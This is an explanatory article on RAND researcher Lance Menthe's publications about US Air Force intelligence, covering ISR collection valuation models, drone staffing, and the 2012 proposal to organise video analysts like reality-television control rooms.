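# Lance Menthe: career and research on Air Force intelligence at RAND

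## Who is Lance Menthe, and what is documented about their career?

Lance Menthe is a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit that does research and analysis for policymakers. Menthe has published more on US Air Force intelligence than on any other subject, covering how the service collects it from aircraft and how its analysts and commanders use it. These reports date from 2008 to 2025, and many of those published since 2020 deal with artificial intelligence. Menthe wrote almost all the reports with coauthors, and the Air Force sponsored almost all of them.

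Far more is documented about Lance Menthe's reports than about Menthe. RAND's *Lance Menthe* page lists 29 titles with their years. It does not give a job title, degrees, scientific field, earlier posts, teaching or management experience, or the year Menthe joined RAND. The reports add little about Menthe. RAND's *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), with Menthe as lead author, has no section about its authors. RAND's web page for *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, by Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025), lists ten names without biographies. That page, dated 31 March 2025, is the latest evidence of Menthe's position, and it describes the ten only as "RAND researchers".

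The oldest publications are from 2008, but Menthe may have arrived at RAND earlier, because its studies can take a long time to be published. The 2012 report, for example, came out of a study for fiscal years 2009 and 2010.

### Project AIR FORCE

This work is done at Project AIR FORCE (PAF), the RAND division that serves as the US Air Force's federally funded research centre for studies and analyses. Such a centre is a private organisation that the government pays to do research. PAF compares policy options for the Air Force, on anything from developing new forces to keeping existing ones ready for combat, and it covers space and cyber forces as well as aircraft. Menthe's 2012 report was part of Force Modernization and Employment, one of PAF's four programmes that year. According to RAND's *James S. Chow* page, the division's director is Chow, a senior engineer who has worked on aircraft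 survivability and electronic warfare.

Intelligence is a small part of PAF's work. RAND's *All Publications* list for the division includes the 2025 sense-making report alongside titles on fighter-pilot retention, civilian hiring, Chinese nuclear strategy and electric vertical take-off aircraft. A large part of the list is about personnel.

### From the camera to the commander

Menthe's reports on intelligence are easier to follow if you know how the Air Force produces it. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) covers planning and carrying out the collection of information by aircraft, satellites and other sensors, and converting that information into intelligence for military users. The conversion is called processing, exploitation and dissemination (PED). Processing puts the raw data into a form analysts can use, exploitation is the analysis, and dissemination is delivery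 of the results to whoever needs them. The Air Force does most of its PED through the Distributed Common Ground System (DCGS), a global network of sites and analysts that it formally classes as a weapon system.

Suppose that around 2011 a ground commander in Afghanistan suspects that someone is burying bombs beside a road and asks for a drone to watch it. The Air Force calls drones such as the Predator and Reaper remotely piloted aircraft (RPAs). As Menthe's team described the arrangement in the 2012 RAND report, a crew in the region launches the aircraft, because Predators and Reapers could not yet take off or land by themselves and needed a pilot within sight of them. The pilot and sensor operator who then fly the mission may be on the other side of the world, for instance at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, connected to the aircraft by satellite and fibre-optic links. The sensor operator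 points the camera where the ground commander wants it. The camera films a narrow patch of ground at 30 frames a second, in colour by day or in infrared at any hour.

The analysts usually work at yet another location. The DCGS had a dozen or so ground stations at the time, and a tasking order divided the PED work among them in advance, although sites traded jobs when weather, time zones and technical faults disrupted the plan. To turn the feed into intelligence that the commander can act on, a crew at one of these stations watches the video, works out what is happening beside the road and reports to the unit on the ground, partly by typing into chat rooms.

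This takes a lot of people. The Air Force counted its drone operations in "combat air patrols". A patrol is the capability to watch a region or support a mission around the clock, and it takes several aircraft. Using Air Force figures, Menthe and colleagues put the maximum for one patrol at 192 airmen: 49 to control the mission, 59 to launch, recover and maintain the aircraft, and 84, the largest group, for PED. Thirty of those 84 only analysed video. The figures allow for shifts, leave and illness, but patrols that share a site need fewer people. The team remarked that manpower might turn out to be the hardest part of adding more unmanned aircraft. Much of Menthe's work on intelligence starts from some version of this problem, in which sensors multiply faster than the people who can make use of them.

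### Twenty-nine entries, about twenty-three studies

RAND's list for Menthe has 29 entries, but RAND often publishes one study in several pieces, and counting each study once gives 23. The F-35 study and the study of the electromagnetic spectrum each have a full report and an executive summary. Two studies from 2021 have two volumes each, and *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (2024) has three entries, for volumes 1, 2 and 4.

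| Subject | Entries | Separate studies | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence collection and analysis | 10 | 9 | 2008–2021 |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | 7 | 4 | 2020–2025 |
| Graph theory and the Sentinel missile | 3 | 3 | 2021, 2024 |
| Remotely piloted aircraft | 2 | 2 | 2012, 2014 |
| Command and control, allocation of forces | 2 | 2 | 2008, 2018 |
| F-35 basing | 2 | 1 | 2013 |
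| Electromagnetic spectrum | 2 | 1 | 2023 |
| Air Force capability pipeline | 1 | 1 | 2023 |

The grouping is based on titles, and a few could fit in a different group. The 2025 sense-making report is as much about intelligence as about artificial intelligence. *Virtual Collaboration for a Distributed Enterprise* (2013) is in the first row only because its title seems to describe the DCGS. The count of 23 is also slightly uncertain, because two of the 2008 titles are nearly the same and may well be two accounts of one project: *Methodology for Improving the Planning, Execution, and Assessment of Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Operations* and *New Approaches to Planning, Executing, and Assessing Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Operations*.

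Menthe's publication list can also understate Menthe's work, since not everything a RAND team writes becomes public. The study behind the 2012 report produced a companion, *Emerging Technologies for Intelligence Analysts*, with Amado Cordova as first author and Menthe as second, which was still an unpublished draft in 2012. The list has no entry under that title, although a 2013 report, *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, covers a similar subject.

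The output is uneven over time. Four entries date from 2008, including the Collections Operations Model, a tool for analysing ISR operations. Seven more appeared between 2012 and 2014, including the 2012 report, which drew lessons for drone video from reality television. Only two reports followed before 2020, one in 2016 and one in 2018. The remaining sixteen entries, more than half the list, have appeared since 2020. They include a 2021 study of the value of intelligence from Air Force aircraft, and all seven of the entries with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in their titles. The closest earlier title is *Allocation of Forces, Fires, and Effects Using Genetic Algorithms* (2008). A genetic algorithm searches for solutions by keeping the better candidates, then mixing and altering them to get new ones, so some interest in computational methods was there from the start.

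### Work outside intelligence

*Assessment of Beddown Alternatives for the F-35* (2013) is about "beddown," the Air Force's word for stationing aircraft, with their crews and support, at particular airfields. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (2023) is about the contest over the frequencies that radars, radios and jammers use, against opponents who can quickly change how they use them.

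The missile work is more mathematical. Sentinel, formerly called the Ground Based Strategic Deterrent, is the land-based nuclear missile that the Air Force is developing to replace the Minuteman III. Menthe is among those credited with a 2021 report on graph-theoretic algorithms for prioritising and scheduling work in that programme. A graph is a set of points with links between them. If each point is a task and each link means that one task has to wait for another, an algorithm can find a workable order for thousands of tasks. *A Primer on Graph-Theoretic Models and Metrics* (2024) applies the same mathematics to robustness, which is roughly how well a network holds together when some of its points or links fail. Its title does not mention Sentinel. Another 2024 report, whose title does, covers digital engineering, the practice of designing and managing a system through shared computer models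 and data instead of separate paper documents. It examines how the products of that practice could help connect the different processes of an acquisition programme.

### The coauthors

Several of the same researchers worked on successive intelligence reports, which makes the reports something like one continuing programme. Sherrill Lingel was first author of the 2008 methodology report, followed by Carl Rhodes, Amado Cordova, Jeff Hagen, Joel Kvitky and Menthe. Rhodes and Hagen had already written a framework for planning ISR operations with Mark Westergren in 2007, so Menthe's first reports on the subject continued work that others had begun. Menthe was first author of the 2012 report, followed by Cordova, Rhodes, Rachel Costello and Jeffrey Sullivan. Cordova and Rhodes also worked on its unpublished companion.

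Brien Alkire was first author of two later reports, and Lawrence Hanser worked on both. *Leveraging the Past to Prepare for the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* (2016) has fifteen authors, including Abbie Tingstad (second), Cordova and Menthe. *Command and Control of Joint Air Operations in the Pacific* (2018) has nine, with Lingel second. It is about command and control (C2), which is how commanders and their staffs plan and direct military forces. According to RAND's *Brien Alkire* page, Alkire is a senior operations researcher with a doctorate in electrical engineering from the University of California, Los Angeles, who trained as an algorithm designer and now works on military space, electronic warfare and the policy implications of artificial intelligence. Alkire also developed a tabletop exercise for testing how well command organisations cope with risk.

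Kristin Warren is first author of the 2025 sense-making report, and Menthe is second. None of the other eight authors worked on the 2008, 2012, 2016 or 2018 reports just described. Menthe is the only person who worked on all five.

### Reading a team report

A PAF study begins with a client. Five offices and officials of the Air Force's intelligence staff sponsored the work behind the 2012 RAND report, from the Deputy Chief of Staff for ISR to a technical adviser, and the authors thanked their sponsors for "thoughtful guidance throughout this project". Air Force personnel at several DCGS sites received the team and explained their work. Three Air Force fellows at RAND advised on nearly every part of the project. The 2025 report began in a similar way, with an assignment to study what the Department of the Air Force will need for sense-making over the next decade. (Sense-making here means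 combining information from several kinds of intelligence to understand a situation, for example to find, fix and track a target.)

PAF describes its analyses as independent, and nothing in this arrangement shows otherwise. But the client chooses the subject of the study and supplies much of the access and data. Such reports are therefore likely to be well informed about how the Air Force operates, but to include little discussion of whether it should be doing what is being studied. That limit comes with the commission and shouldn't be taken as Menthe's personal view of drone warfare or military AI.

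RAND says that all its research reports undergo rigorous peer review before publication, as part of a "robust quality assurance process". The long acknowledgments in the 2012 report do not identify any reviewers, so an outsider cannot tell how demanding they were or what changed as a result. Peer review is a reason to trust that the work is competent, but it also makes the text even less the work of any single author. RAND adds that its publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors, but this disclaimer does not distinguish one author's views from another's.

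The order of names gives a little information about Menthe's role. In the 2016 report the thirteen authors after Alkire and Tingstad are listed alphabetically, as are the seven after Alkire and Lingel in the 2018 report, so Menthe's place, ninth in one and eighth in the other, doesn't show how much Menthe contributed. In the 2012 report Menthe's name comes first, out of alphabetical order. In the report by Warren and colleagues, Warren and Menthe come first, also out of alphabetical order, while the other eight names fall into two alphabetical runs. This suggests that Warren and Menthe led the work, though RAND's page does not spell out who did what. For most of the other reports, the safest reading is that Menthe was willing to sign the conclusions. The author lists don't show whether Menthe proposed those conclusions, argued against an earlier draft or worked only on a technical part.

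## How did Menthe and colleagues model and value intelligence collection?

Commanders ask for more intelligence than the Air Force can collect, so someone has to turn down some requests. In *Improving Outcomes*, Air Force officers Haugh and Leonard call the demand for ISR from the combatant commands, which run American military operations around the world, "seemingly insatiable". In a joint task force, which draws on several armed services, a collection manager merges the requests into one list in order of priority.

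A list like that works badly when something unexpected happens. RAND's *New Tools Can Make Intelligence Collection More Responsive to Time-Sensitive Targets* explains that some important targets appear without warning and soon move on, so the right sensor has to be nearby already or be pulled quickly off another job. A ranking puts requests in order, but it doesn't show how much more one is worth than another, or whether a poor chance at an important target is worth more than a good chance at a minor one. Rhodes, Hagen and Westergren (2007), in *A Strategies-to-Tasks Framework for Planning and Executing Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance (ISR)*, proposed that officers compare the value of an improvised collection directly with that of the collections already planned.

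### Tying a collection to an objective

Menthe joined this line of work as a coauthor of the 2008 methodology report by Lingel and colleagues. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the first of the team's three recommendations was that daily planning should connect the top commander's guidance to operational objectives, then to tasks, and then to specific collections. For example, if the commander wants control of the air, one objective might be to destroy the enemy's mobile missile launchers, one task might be to find the launchers in a certain district, and the collection might be a radar image of three valleys at dawn. The image's value then comes from the commander's guidance, and an officer can compare it with the value of any other image.

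The second recommendation was a set of models that would let planners test a day's collection plan before flying it. Time-sensitive targets appear during the simulated battle, so a plan that looks efficient beforehand may do badly if it leaves no aircraft within reach of them.

Third, the team wanted the Air Force to assess the entire process, including how well the collection had served the commander's objectives. Planners estimate the value of a collection before seeing the results, and if nobody checks those estimates afterwards, they can repeat the same mistakes in the next day's plan.

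### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and a deliberately simple scoring rule to show the logic. It does not reproduce the team's own formula.

An aircraft is due to photograph three supply depots. A usable photograph of each depot is worth 10 points to the campaign, and the aircraft has a 90 per cent chance of getting one. Then a report comes in of a missile launcher, worth 60 points if the aircraft finds it. The launcher has a 50 per cent chance of still being there when the aircraft arrives. If it is, the sensor has an 80 per cent chance of spotting it in clear weather and a 50 per cent chance in cloud. Diverting to look for the launcher would leave time to photograph only one depot.

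| Choice | Depots | Launcher | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the plan | 3 × 10 × 0.9 = 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Divert, clear weather | 1 × 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 60 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24 | 33 |
| Divert, cloud | 1 × 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 60 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15 | 24 |

The aircraft should divert in clear weather but not in cloud. This result depends heavily on the launcher being worth 60 points. If it were worth only 45, the two choices would have equal value even in clear weather. Engineers can measure how well a sensor works through cloud, but a launcher's value depends on what the commander is trying to do, so the team began with objectives.

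The calculation also assumes that the chance to photograph the depots is lost permanently. If another aircraft could photograph them the next day with little harm from the delay, diverting would lose less value than the table shows.

### Simulating the collectors

One aircraft and four targets fit in a table, but a campaign has many aircraft, each affecting what the others can do. To simulate this, Menthe and Sullivan (2008) introduced the Collections Operations Model in *A RAND analysis tool for intelligence, surveillance, and reconnaissance*, a report of about 20 pages with Menthe as lead author. RAND describes the model as a "stochastic, agent-based simulation". "Stochastic" means that chance decides some of the events, so the same plan can succeed in one run and fail in the next, and analysts have to look at the spread of results over many runs. "Agent-based" means that the program represents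 the participants separately and the course of events emerges from how they interact.

The model runs inside the System Effectiveness Analysis Simulation (SEAS), software originally used to judge the military usefulness of space systems. According to ExoAnalytic, a company that offers SEAS, the simulation's agents are units and platforms, such as aircraft, satellites and ground vehicles. The analyst specifies these agents, their sensors and communications, and the rules they follow. The agents act on what they have perceived, which may differ from what is there. A late report can therefore send a simulated aircraft to a road that the target has already left. A simple count of aircraft and sensors would miss this kind of failure.

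The model produces the result of the simulated operation, which analysts can compare across different forces and plans. RAND says the model can help with the mix of forces, the effectiveness of systems, concepts of operations (how a force intends to use its equipment), and basing and logistics. That list does not include the value of a particular piece of information to the person who receives it. The agents also cannot show judgement beyond their rules. If the rules for a headquarters are unrealistic, running the model a thousand times will make the results more precise but will not correct that error.

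### How many drones does a mission need?

Much of the later modelling was about remotely piloted aircraft. *Methodologies for Analyzing Remotely Piloted Aircraft in Future Roles and Missions* (2012), a briefing that lists Menthe as an author, describes a suite of tools for deciding what else the Air Force might do with its growing drone fleet. Separate tools cover which aircraft to use and how, how well sensors perform against different targets, the effects of weapons, the environment and the aircraft's chances of survival. Others cover the computing and analysis needed once the data arrive, which was sensible to include because each patrol already required many people. The results feed into two larger models. The Systems and CONOPS Operational Effectiveness Model (SCOPEM) simulates a mission ("CONOPS" is short for concepts of operations), and the Force Structure Effectiveness model covers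 a campaign.

Two years later, Menthe led a more specific study, *The Effectiveness of Remotely Piloted Aircraft in a Permissive Hunter-Killer Scenario* (Menthe, Hura and Rhodes, 2014), which simulated drones that have to find, track and destroy a target. In a "permissive" scenario, enemy air defences do not threaten the aircraft. The team wanted to know whether a few large drones or a larger number of small ones would do the job better, and how darkness, fog and cloud cover would change the answer.

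The simulated sensors varied with the size of the drone. Popular Science's *U.S. Military Needs More Drones, Not Better Ones* reported that large drones could fly above the clouds and still follow vehicles. Small drones carried fewer and lighter sensors, so they had to fly below the clouds or risk losing the target. Reapers and most other large drones could complete the mission alone and did better in pairs. Small drones sometimes succeeded alone but were much more effective in groups of two or three.

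The magazine's headline overstates these results. Extra aircraft made up for some of what the small drones lacked, but the large ones could work from above the weather because they had better sensors. The permissive setting also favours drones that have to fly low, because a country with working air defences could shoot them down when they descended below the clouds.

### Allocating forces and arranging headquarters

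Two other studies applied formal methods to decisions outside intelligence collection. *Allocation of Forces, Fires, and Effects Using Genetic Algorithms* (Pernin, Comanor and colleagues, 2008), with Menthe third of five authors, covers a decision aid for ground combat. RAND says that the model takes information about the terrain and about friendly and enemy forces, finds preferred routes around the enemy and then allocates forces to those routes. Ten units can be assigned to five routes in nearly ten million ways. A genetic algorithm can look for a good assignment without trying them all, though it usually can't guarantee the best.

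Ten years later Menthe contributed, as one of nine authors, to *Command and Control of Joint Air Operations in the Pacific* (Alkire, Lingel and colleagues, 2018), which used little simulation. The team concluded that nobody yet had a good way to quantify how much human decisions at a headquarters contribute to an operation's outcome. They instead compared organisations by staffing, structure and risk. In one arrangement the regional commander ran everything from Hawaii, and in the other the commander set up joint task forces with their own air commanders further forward. To identify risks, the team ran a tabletop exercise in which participants imagined that an operation had already happened, went through it mission by mission, and named the assumptions that could have failed.

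In a major war, the task forces needed 944 Air Force staff and direct command needed 447. Participants found ten risks with the task forces and four with direct command. For disaster relief in the Philippines, the task forces needed 444 staff and direct command 253, and each arrangement had ten risks. These counts are a rough guide, since one grave risk can outweigh several small ones, and the team also had participants rank the risks. Direct command looks better on these figures for a war, but the team insisted that there is "never one clear winner", since staff, for example, can always be cut until performance suffers.

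### What is an hour of surveillance worth?

The Air Force's intelligence directorate asked RAND how much the Predator and Reaper had contributed to operations under US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East. The team found that the Air Force had no consistent way to answer such questions and, with the sponsor's agreement, changed the project to designing one. The resulting report, *Assessing the Value of Intelligence Collected by U.S. Air Force Airborne Intelligence* (Tingstad, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2021), lists Menthe third of nine authors. The team had given its findings to the Air Force in September 2017, so the report's description of Air Force practice was about four years old at publication.

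Many Air Force organisations did not regularly assess their airborne ISR. Those that did tended to count quantities such as hours of surveillance. Hours are easy to record, but they measure effort. An aircraft can circle an empty house for ten hours, while another finds the right vehicle in five minutes. Image counts have the same weakness, since a thousand pictures may leave a commander no better informed than one. Judging units by such totals also gives them a reason to fly longer and photograph more, whether or not anyone needs the results.

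Others in the service were worried about this too. *Assessing ISR* (2017), an article in an Air Force journal, opens with Charles Handy's warning about the belief that "what can't be easily measured really doesn't exist".

Tingstad and colleagues did not want to throw the counts away. They proposed weighing costs against benefits in five steps:

1. Identify the decision that the assessment is for. Buying aircraft years ahead calls for different evidence from moving one this afternoon.
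2. Choose indicators of cost and benefit that suit the decision.
3. Collect the data.
4. Analyse real operations, simulations or both.
5. Give the results to the people making the decision.

To assess benefits, an assessor asks whether the information was relevant to the commander's objectives and whether the commander could use it to make a decision. Because this can't be observed directly, the team suggested proxies such as the number of objects that analysts positively identified. To assess costs, the assessor counts hours, aircraft and staff and records what they were used for. The team classified ISR roles at five levels of detail, from broad categories such as targeting down to single pieces of information. This is close to the 2008 report's idea of linking objectives to collections, and the team cites that report.

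They applied the analysis to three examples. The first is a fuller version of the choice between depots and a launcher. Aircraft are watching a list of "high-value individuals", people whom the military wants to find and perhaps kill, when a chance arises to locate the eighth person on it. The analyst must decide whether that chance justifies diverting aircraft from the others, and faces a similar choice a few hours later. In the second example, planners divide sensors between two theatres of war according to how often each needs another look at its targets.

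The third example used SCOPEM, the mission model from the 2012 tools, to simulate a strike on an individual at a compound. The team varied the number of drones from one to three, changed the cloud cover, and in some runs added intelligence from other sources. They measured how accurately the drones located the target and counted the civilians present, how the strikes turned out, how long they took and how many opportunities the force missed. Three drones log three times as many hours as one even if the third adds nothing. These measures can show whether it helped, for instance by spotting a civilian the other two had missed.

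Menthe and colleagues call their examples notional. The examples show that an analyst could carry out the method, but not that it has led anyone to a better decision in a real operation. The original question about Predators and Reapers still has no numerical answer.

Using the method in practice would also require much better records than the Air Force had. Analysts often did not know why a commander had wanted a collection, or whether it had helped. The team suggested adding a field for target priority to the main mission database, along with automatic checks for misspellings and logical contradictions. They also proposed asking users to score the intelligence they received.

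Some limits would remain even with good data. The authors accept that a commander's decision is "ultimately a subjective process", which their indicators only approximate. They warn that assessments have to allow for an enemy who hides or deceives, since a target that an aircraft positively identifies may be a decoy. They also say their framework would need substantial review and further analytic methods before anyone could use it to examine a major intelligence failure.

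## What did they propose for the flood of drone video?

Around 2010 the Air Force was collecting more than 10,000 hours of motion imagery a month over Iraq and Afghanistan, and its analysts watched all of it live. In RAND's 2012 report on motion imagery, Menthe and four coauthors argued that it would soon be impossible for analysts to keep watching everything live.

The growth in drone video came partly from more patrols. The Air Force had planned to reach 50 Predator and Reaper patrols by 2013, and a Pentagon review had just raised the goal to 65. But each of those aircraft carried a single camera with a narrow view, which the team counted as one "motion imagery spot", and new sensors would soon provide many more spots per aircraft. Gorgon Stare, which the Air Force began fitting to Reapers in 2011, films several square kilometres at two frames a second. Operators can extract ten or more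 windows from that picture, each covering about as much ground as an ordinary drone camera. ARGUS, a 1.8-gigapixel system then in development, could provide 65 windows. By Air Force projections, the number of spots would rise from fewer than 60 to nearly 4,000 by 2015.

At the official 30 video analysts per spot, 3,900 spots would need 117,000 people, about a third of the active-duty Air Force. Menthe and colleagues called this a "scare number" and did not expect it to come true. The official figure assumed a crew of seven on each shift, but real crews usually had three or four, so actual staffing would roughly halve the total, which would still be far too many people. The team wanted the Air Force to stop tying the number of analysts to the number of feeds, and they looked to industries that had handled video for decades for other ways of working.

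### How many screens can one person watch?

The obvious way to save labor is to give each analyst several screens, as security companies do. The best evidence on how much this hurts detection was about forty years old. After a run of prison escapes in the early 1970s, the British government put cameras in prison grounds, and A. H. Tickner and colleagues tested how well people could monitor the video. They staged footage of prisoners doing routine work, mixed in a few suspicious incidents, such as a prisoner running, and asked viewers to press a button when they saw an incident.

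Viewers with one screen caught every incident. With four or nine screens they caught 83 to 84 per cent and raised more false alarms, and with sixteen they caught 64 per cent at best. They also got worse after about an hour. Tickner and colleagues concluded that "only 1 picture should be watched" when viewers must not miss anything.

Missing one incident in six may be tolerable in a shopping centre but not when troops are under fire, so Menthe's team advised the Air Force to keep one analyst watching each feed that needed live monitoring. They expected that many future feeds would not need it. They also drew on a 1996 survey of camera operators in 20 British town centres, who preferred to monitor between one and four screens but found a larger bank of screens useful for an overview.

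### The television crew and the Air Force crew

The team chose reality television over live sport as a model for organising the work. Sports crews are larger, and their events end within hours. A reality show may film around the clock for weeks or months on a tight budget, and its crew has to catch unplanned events. It uses 12 to 16 cameras, which produce about as much video as one DCGS ground station then handled.

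The researchers interviewed people in the industry and watched a control room at work on a live set. They thank five people for describing their jobs at length, so the sample was probably small. The two kinds of crew turned out to have similar jobs:

| Responsibility | Air Force crew | Television crew |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole operation | Mission operations commander | Show-runner |
| Oversee daily work | Imagery mission supervisor | Director |
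| Spot chances to redirect a camera | Correlation analyst, if the crew has one | Director |
| Pass messages | Tactical communicator | Assistant director |
| Write up results | Imagery report editor | Story producer or editor |
| Watch and log the video | Imagery analyst | Associate story producer |

The team was most interested in the director, who watches a wall of screens and sends mobile cameras where they are needed by radio, for example when an argument starts in the kitchen. Intelligence officers call using what one sensor picks up to aim another "cross-cueing". The Air Force supervisor had less authority to do this, and the crew was usually watching video from a single aircraft anyway.

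Television producers also write notes on the footage as they watch, and they follow particular people from camera to camera. They often watch four screens at once because they can correct mistakes later. The finished programme matters most to them, whereas an Air Force crew's main product is its conversation with troops during the mission. The written report is mostly a record of that conversation.

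The team listed many limits to the comparison. A producer knows who everyone on screen is, has at least a loose script, and can put a microphone on the whole cast, while an analyst may be trying to work out who a stranger is and what that person intends.

### Four recommendations

The first recommendation was that exploitation crews adopt the control room format, with rows of workstations facing a shared display. The display would show all the video the room was handling and, where possible, radar detections, signals intelligence and the positions of friendly troops. Television professionals were astonished that the Air Force did not already work this way. Some small DCGS sites came close. Others put the commander in the middle of a circle, or grouped different kinds of analyst in "pods", which the team thought would not work for a crew of dozens.

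The second proposal was a searchable database of video and still images for the whole DCGS. At one site the researchers saw an analyst sketch on a sticky note to show a colleague which screenshots to use. Television studios, even poor ones, store their footage with tags and notes so that editors can find a scene without watching everything again. The Air Force could use its chat transcripts in the same way by linking them to the video. Analysts could then also learn when something had not happened, such as when nobody used a road for a week, which incident reports rarely record.

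Third, the team wanted better communication. Analysts commonly had a dozen chat rooms open at once, and the Air Force had a standard vocabulary for radio but not for typed messages. The team proposed creating one for chat, along with a single point of contact for each unit on the ground. They also suggested headsets that turn speech into text, so that analysts could report in the chat rooms without looking away from the video.

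The fourth proposal was the largest change. The Air Force normally assigned each aircraft a fixed-size crew of analysts. Under the "area-centric" arrangement, a crew would instead cover a piece of territory and all the aircraft above it. This crew would do only the work that had to happen within seconds or minutes. A pool of analysts at the same site would do all the less urgent work, including the written reports, and would lend people to the area crew when it got busy.

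One supervisor would act as the crew's director, watching the shared display, asking for changes to where aircraft cameras pointed, and deciding which video needed live viewing and which could wait. The team called this last task "PED triage". A second supervisor would manage the pool. Each communicator would look after one unit on the ground, and a "multisource analyst" would bring in relevant material from other kinds of intelligence.

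### A day over Baghdad

The team illustrated this with a 24-hour scenario loosely based on operations near Baghdad in 2006. Troops plan to set up a patrol base and clear two roads of bombs. Reaper 1 carries an ordinary camera, Reaper 2 also carries Gorgon Stare, and a high-flying Global Hawk uses radar to look for vehicles crossing a river illegally. The crew starts with one video analyst, one communicator, one multisource analyst and the two supervisors. The team stated the totals for midnight and noon, and the other totals below are calculated from the arrivals and departures they described.

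| Time | Event | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | Reaper 1 starts watching the area | 5 |
| 04:00 | Global Hawk starts watching the river | 6 |
| 06:00 | Troops set up the base, and an analyst joins for an hour in case of ambush | 7 |
| 10:00 | Reaper 2 arrives and work starts on the first road | 8 |
| 12:00 | Work starts on the second road | 10 |
| 13:00 | Radar detects a vehicle near the river and a patrol investigates | 12 |
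| 14:00 | The patrol finishes | 10 |
| 16:00 | Global Hawk leaves | 9 |
| 16:30 | Mortar fire, followed by two patrols to its source | 14 |
| 18:00 | Both roads are clear | 5 |

At 13:00 the supervisor suggests sending Reaper 1 with the patrol and using Reaper 2's ordinary camera to watch the base. The analysts who have been watching the base all day keep watching it, now with pictures from Reaper 2. If each crew belonged to an aircraft, the analysts who knew the base would have had to follow the patrol down the river with Reaper 1. After the mortar attack, the multisource analyst and a colleague search recorded Gorgon Stare video for the flash of the launcher and find it. Four more people then join from the pool to support the two patrols.

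The crew averages about seven people over the day, half its peak, which gives an idea of what flexible staffing might save. But the other seven would still have to be on duty in the pool, so the saving depends on whether they have useful work there that can wait.

### What the team did not test

Nobody tried the arrangement, even in an exercise. The team recommended testing the control room at the DCGS's experimental site and including area-centric operations in an exercise. They expected existing supervisors could do the director's job but said an experiment would have to confirm it.

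The scenario also makes the crew's job easy. It assumes enough bandwidth to send the whole Gorgon Stare image to the DCGS, which was not feasible at the time, and the authors chose to make the search for the mortar succeed. The pool always has someone to spare, so the supervisor never faces the hard case for triage, in which several areas get busy at once and one urgent feed must go unwatched in favour of another. The team acknowledged that they had not worked out how many analysts each type of mission needs. Without those figures, they could not say how large a pool should be or how many of the 117,000 notional analysts the Air Force could do without.

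They also expected modest effects at first. With only a handful of feeds at each site, an area crew in 2012 would have looked much like an ordinary one.

### How the press and the Air Force responded

The television comparison attracted attention. Nextgov's *From 'Jersey Shore' to the Drone Wars* named *Rock of Love: Charm School* among the shows whose producers RAND had consulted. It incorrectly reported that analysts would use headphones instead of chat windows; the proposal kept the chat rooms and let analysts dictate into them. Air Force Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* (2012) reprinted the growth charts with the message that the service must "bulk up" its PED force, but Menthe's team had calculated the huge staffing number to show that hiring could not solve the problem.

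Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Let the Machine do It* reported that Lieutenant General Larry James, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, told a conference that a RAND study had found a need for more than 100,000 analysts by 2016. The article does not name the study, but the figure is close to the team's. James proposed automation so that people would not be "looking at full-motion video 24/7".

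Defense One's *What can UAV analysts learn from 'Jersey Shore'?* reported that the Air Force "might soon" adopt the television practices, but none of this coverage records a decision to do so. If control rooms and video databases spread later, it would be hard to attribute that to the report, because parts of the DCGS were already moving that way. The Kansas site used a TiVo, a household video recorder, to replay the feed on a wall 20 to 30 seconds late so that colleagues could check what an analyst had seen. Another site was experimenting with a commercial video archive, though one airman said they had adopted it to make PowerPoint slides more easily.

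### Software that points to the right frame

The 2012 team kept analysts in front of the screens partly because software could not yet replace them. The team also thought remote collaboration tools were too unreliable for live teamwork, so each area crew had to sit in one place. Menthe co-wrote a 2013 report on remote collaboration, *Virtual Collaboration for a Distributed Enterprise*.

In *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, Cordova, Millard and colleagues (2013) examined what video analysts needed, identified software capabilities that could help, and assessed how close each was to being ready. Menthe was the third of five authors. They mainly recommended using the software to direct an analyst's attention to the frames that matter. One technique that would soon be available was background subtraction, in which a program builds a picture of the unchanging scene and marks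 whatever differs from it, such as a person walking across an empty yard.

The team advised the Air Force to concentrate on specific targets and environments, and to invest in systems that draw on several sources of information. They also wanted standard tests with agreed measures and "truthed" data, which is video for which the right answers are already known. If one company's program finds 95 per cent of vehicles in a desert and another's finds 80 per cent in a city, a buyer can't tell which is better without common test footage. The tests also have to count false alarms, because a program that flags every frame would find every vehicle without saving anyone time.

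### From watching everything to searching for answers

By the middle of the decade, the concern had widened from the quantity of video to the kinds of war analysts were ready for. In *Leveraging the Past to Prepare for the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis*, Alkire, Tingstad and colleagues (2016) estimated that 74 per cent of active-duty Air Force personnel had joined in the previous 13 years, and many knew little besides counterinsurgency. The team, which included Menthe, surveyed Air Force intelligence staff, interviewed experts and reviewed earlier studies. Two of their nine lessons were that analysts often lacked the background knowledge to support operations other than counterinsurgency, and that the Air Force made too little use of analysts in its reserves, the other services and allied countries.

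They expected that in a future war, sensors and social media would produce more data than analysts could read, but that analysts would have too little data on what mattered most because a capable enemy would keep aircraft away from it.

For the first half of that problem, they recommended moving from "as-collected" to "on-demand" analysis. Software would tag material as it arrived, as fully as it could, and store it in a shared cloud. Analysts would then search the store for whatever their question required, old or new. People might have to help with tagging until the software improved. The team described as-collected analysis as current practice, so the 2012 report's idea of triage had not become the general rule three years later. Wide-area video was an exception, since analysts reviewed selected windows and left most of the rest unwatched.

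Television was no longer much help as a model, because producers told the team that they still had people view all their footage. One executive responded to the idea of filming things that nobody would watch by asking, "Who'd pay for that?" An intelligence service does pay for it, because it can't know in advance which street will matter. But if the software fails to tag an event, perhaps no one will ever see it. The one-screen rule was meant to prevent such misses, and on-demand analysis accepts some of them in order to handle the volume.

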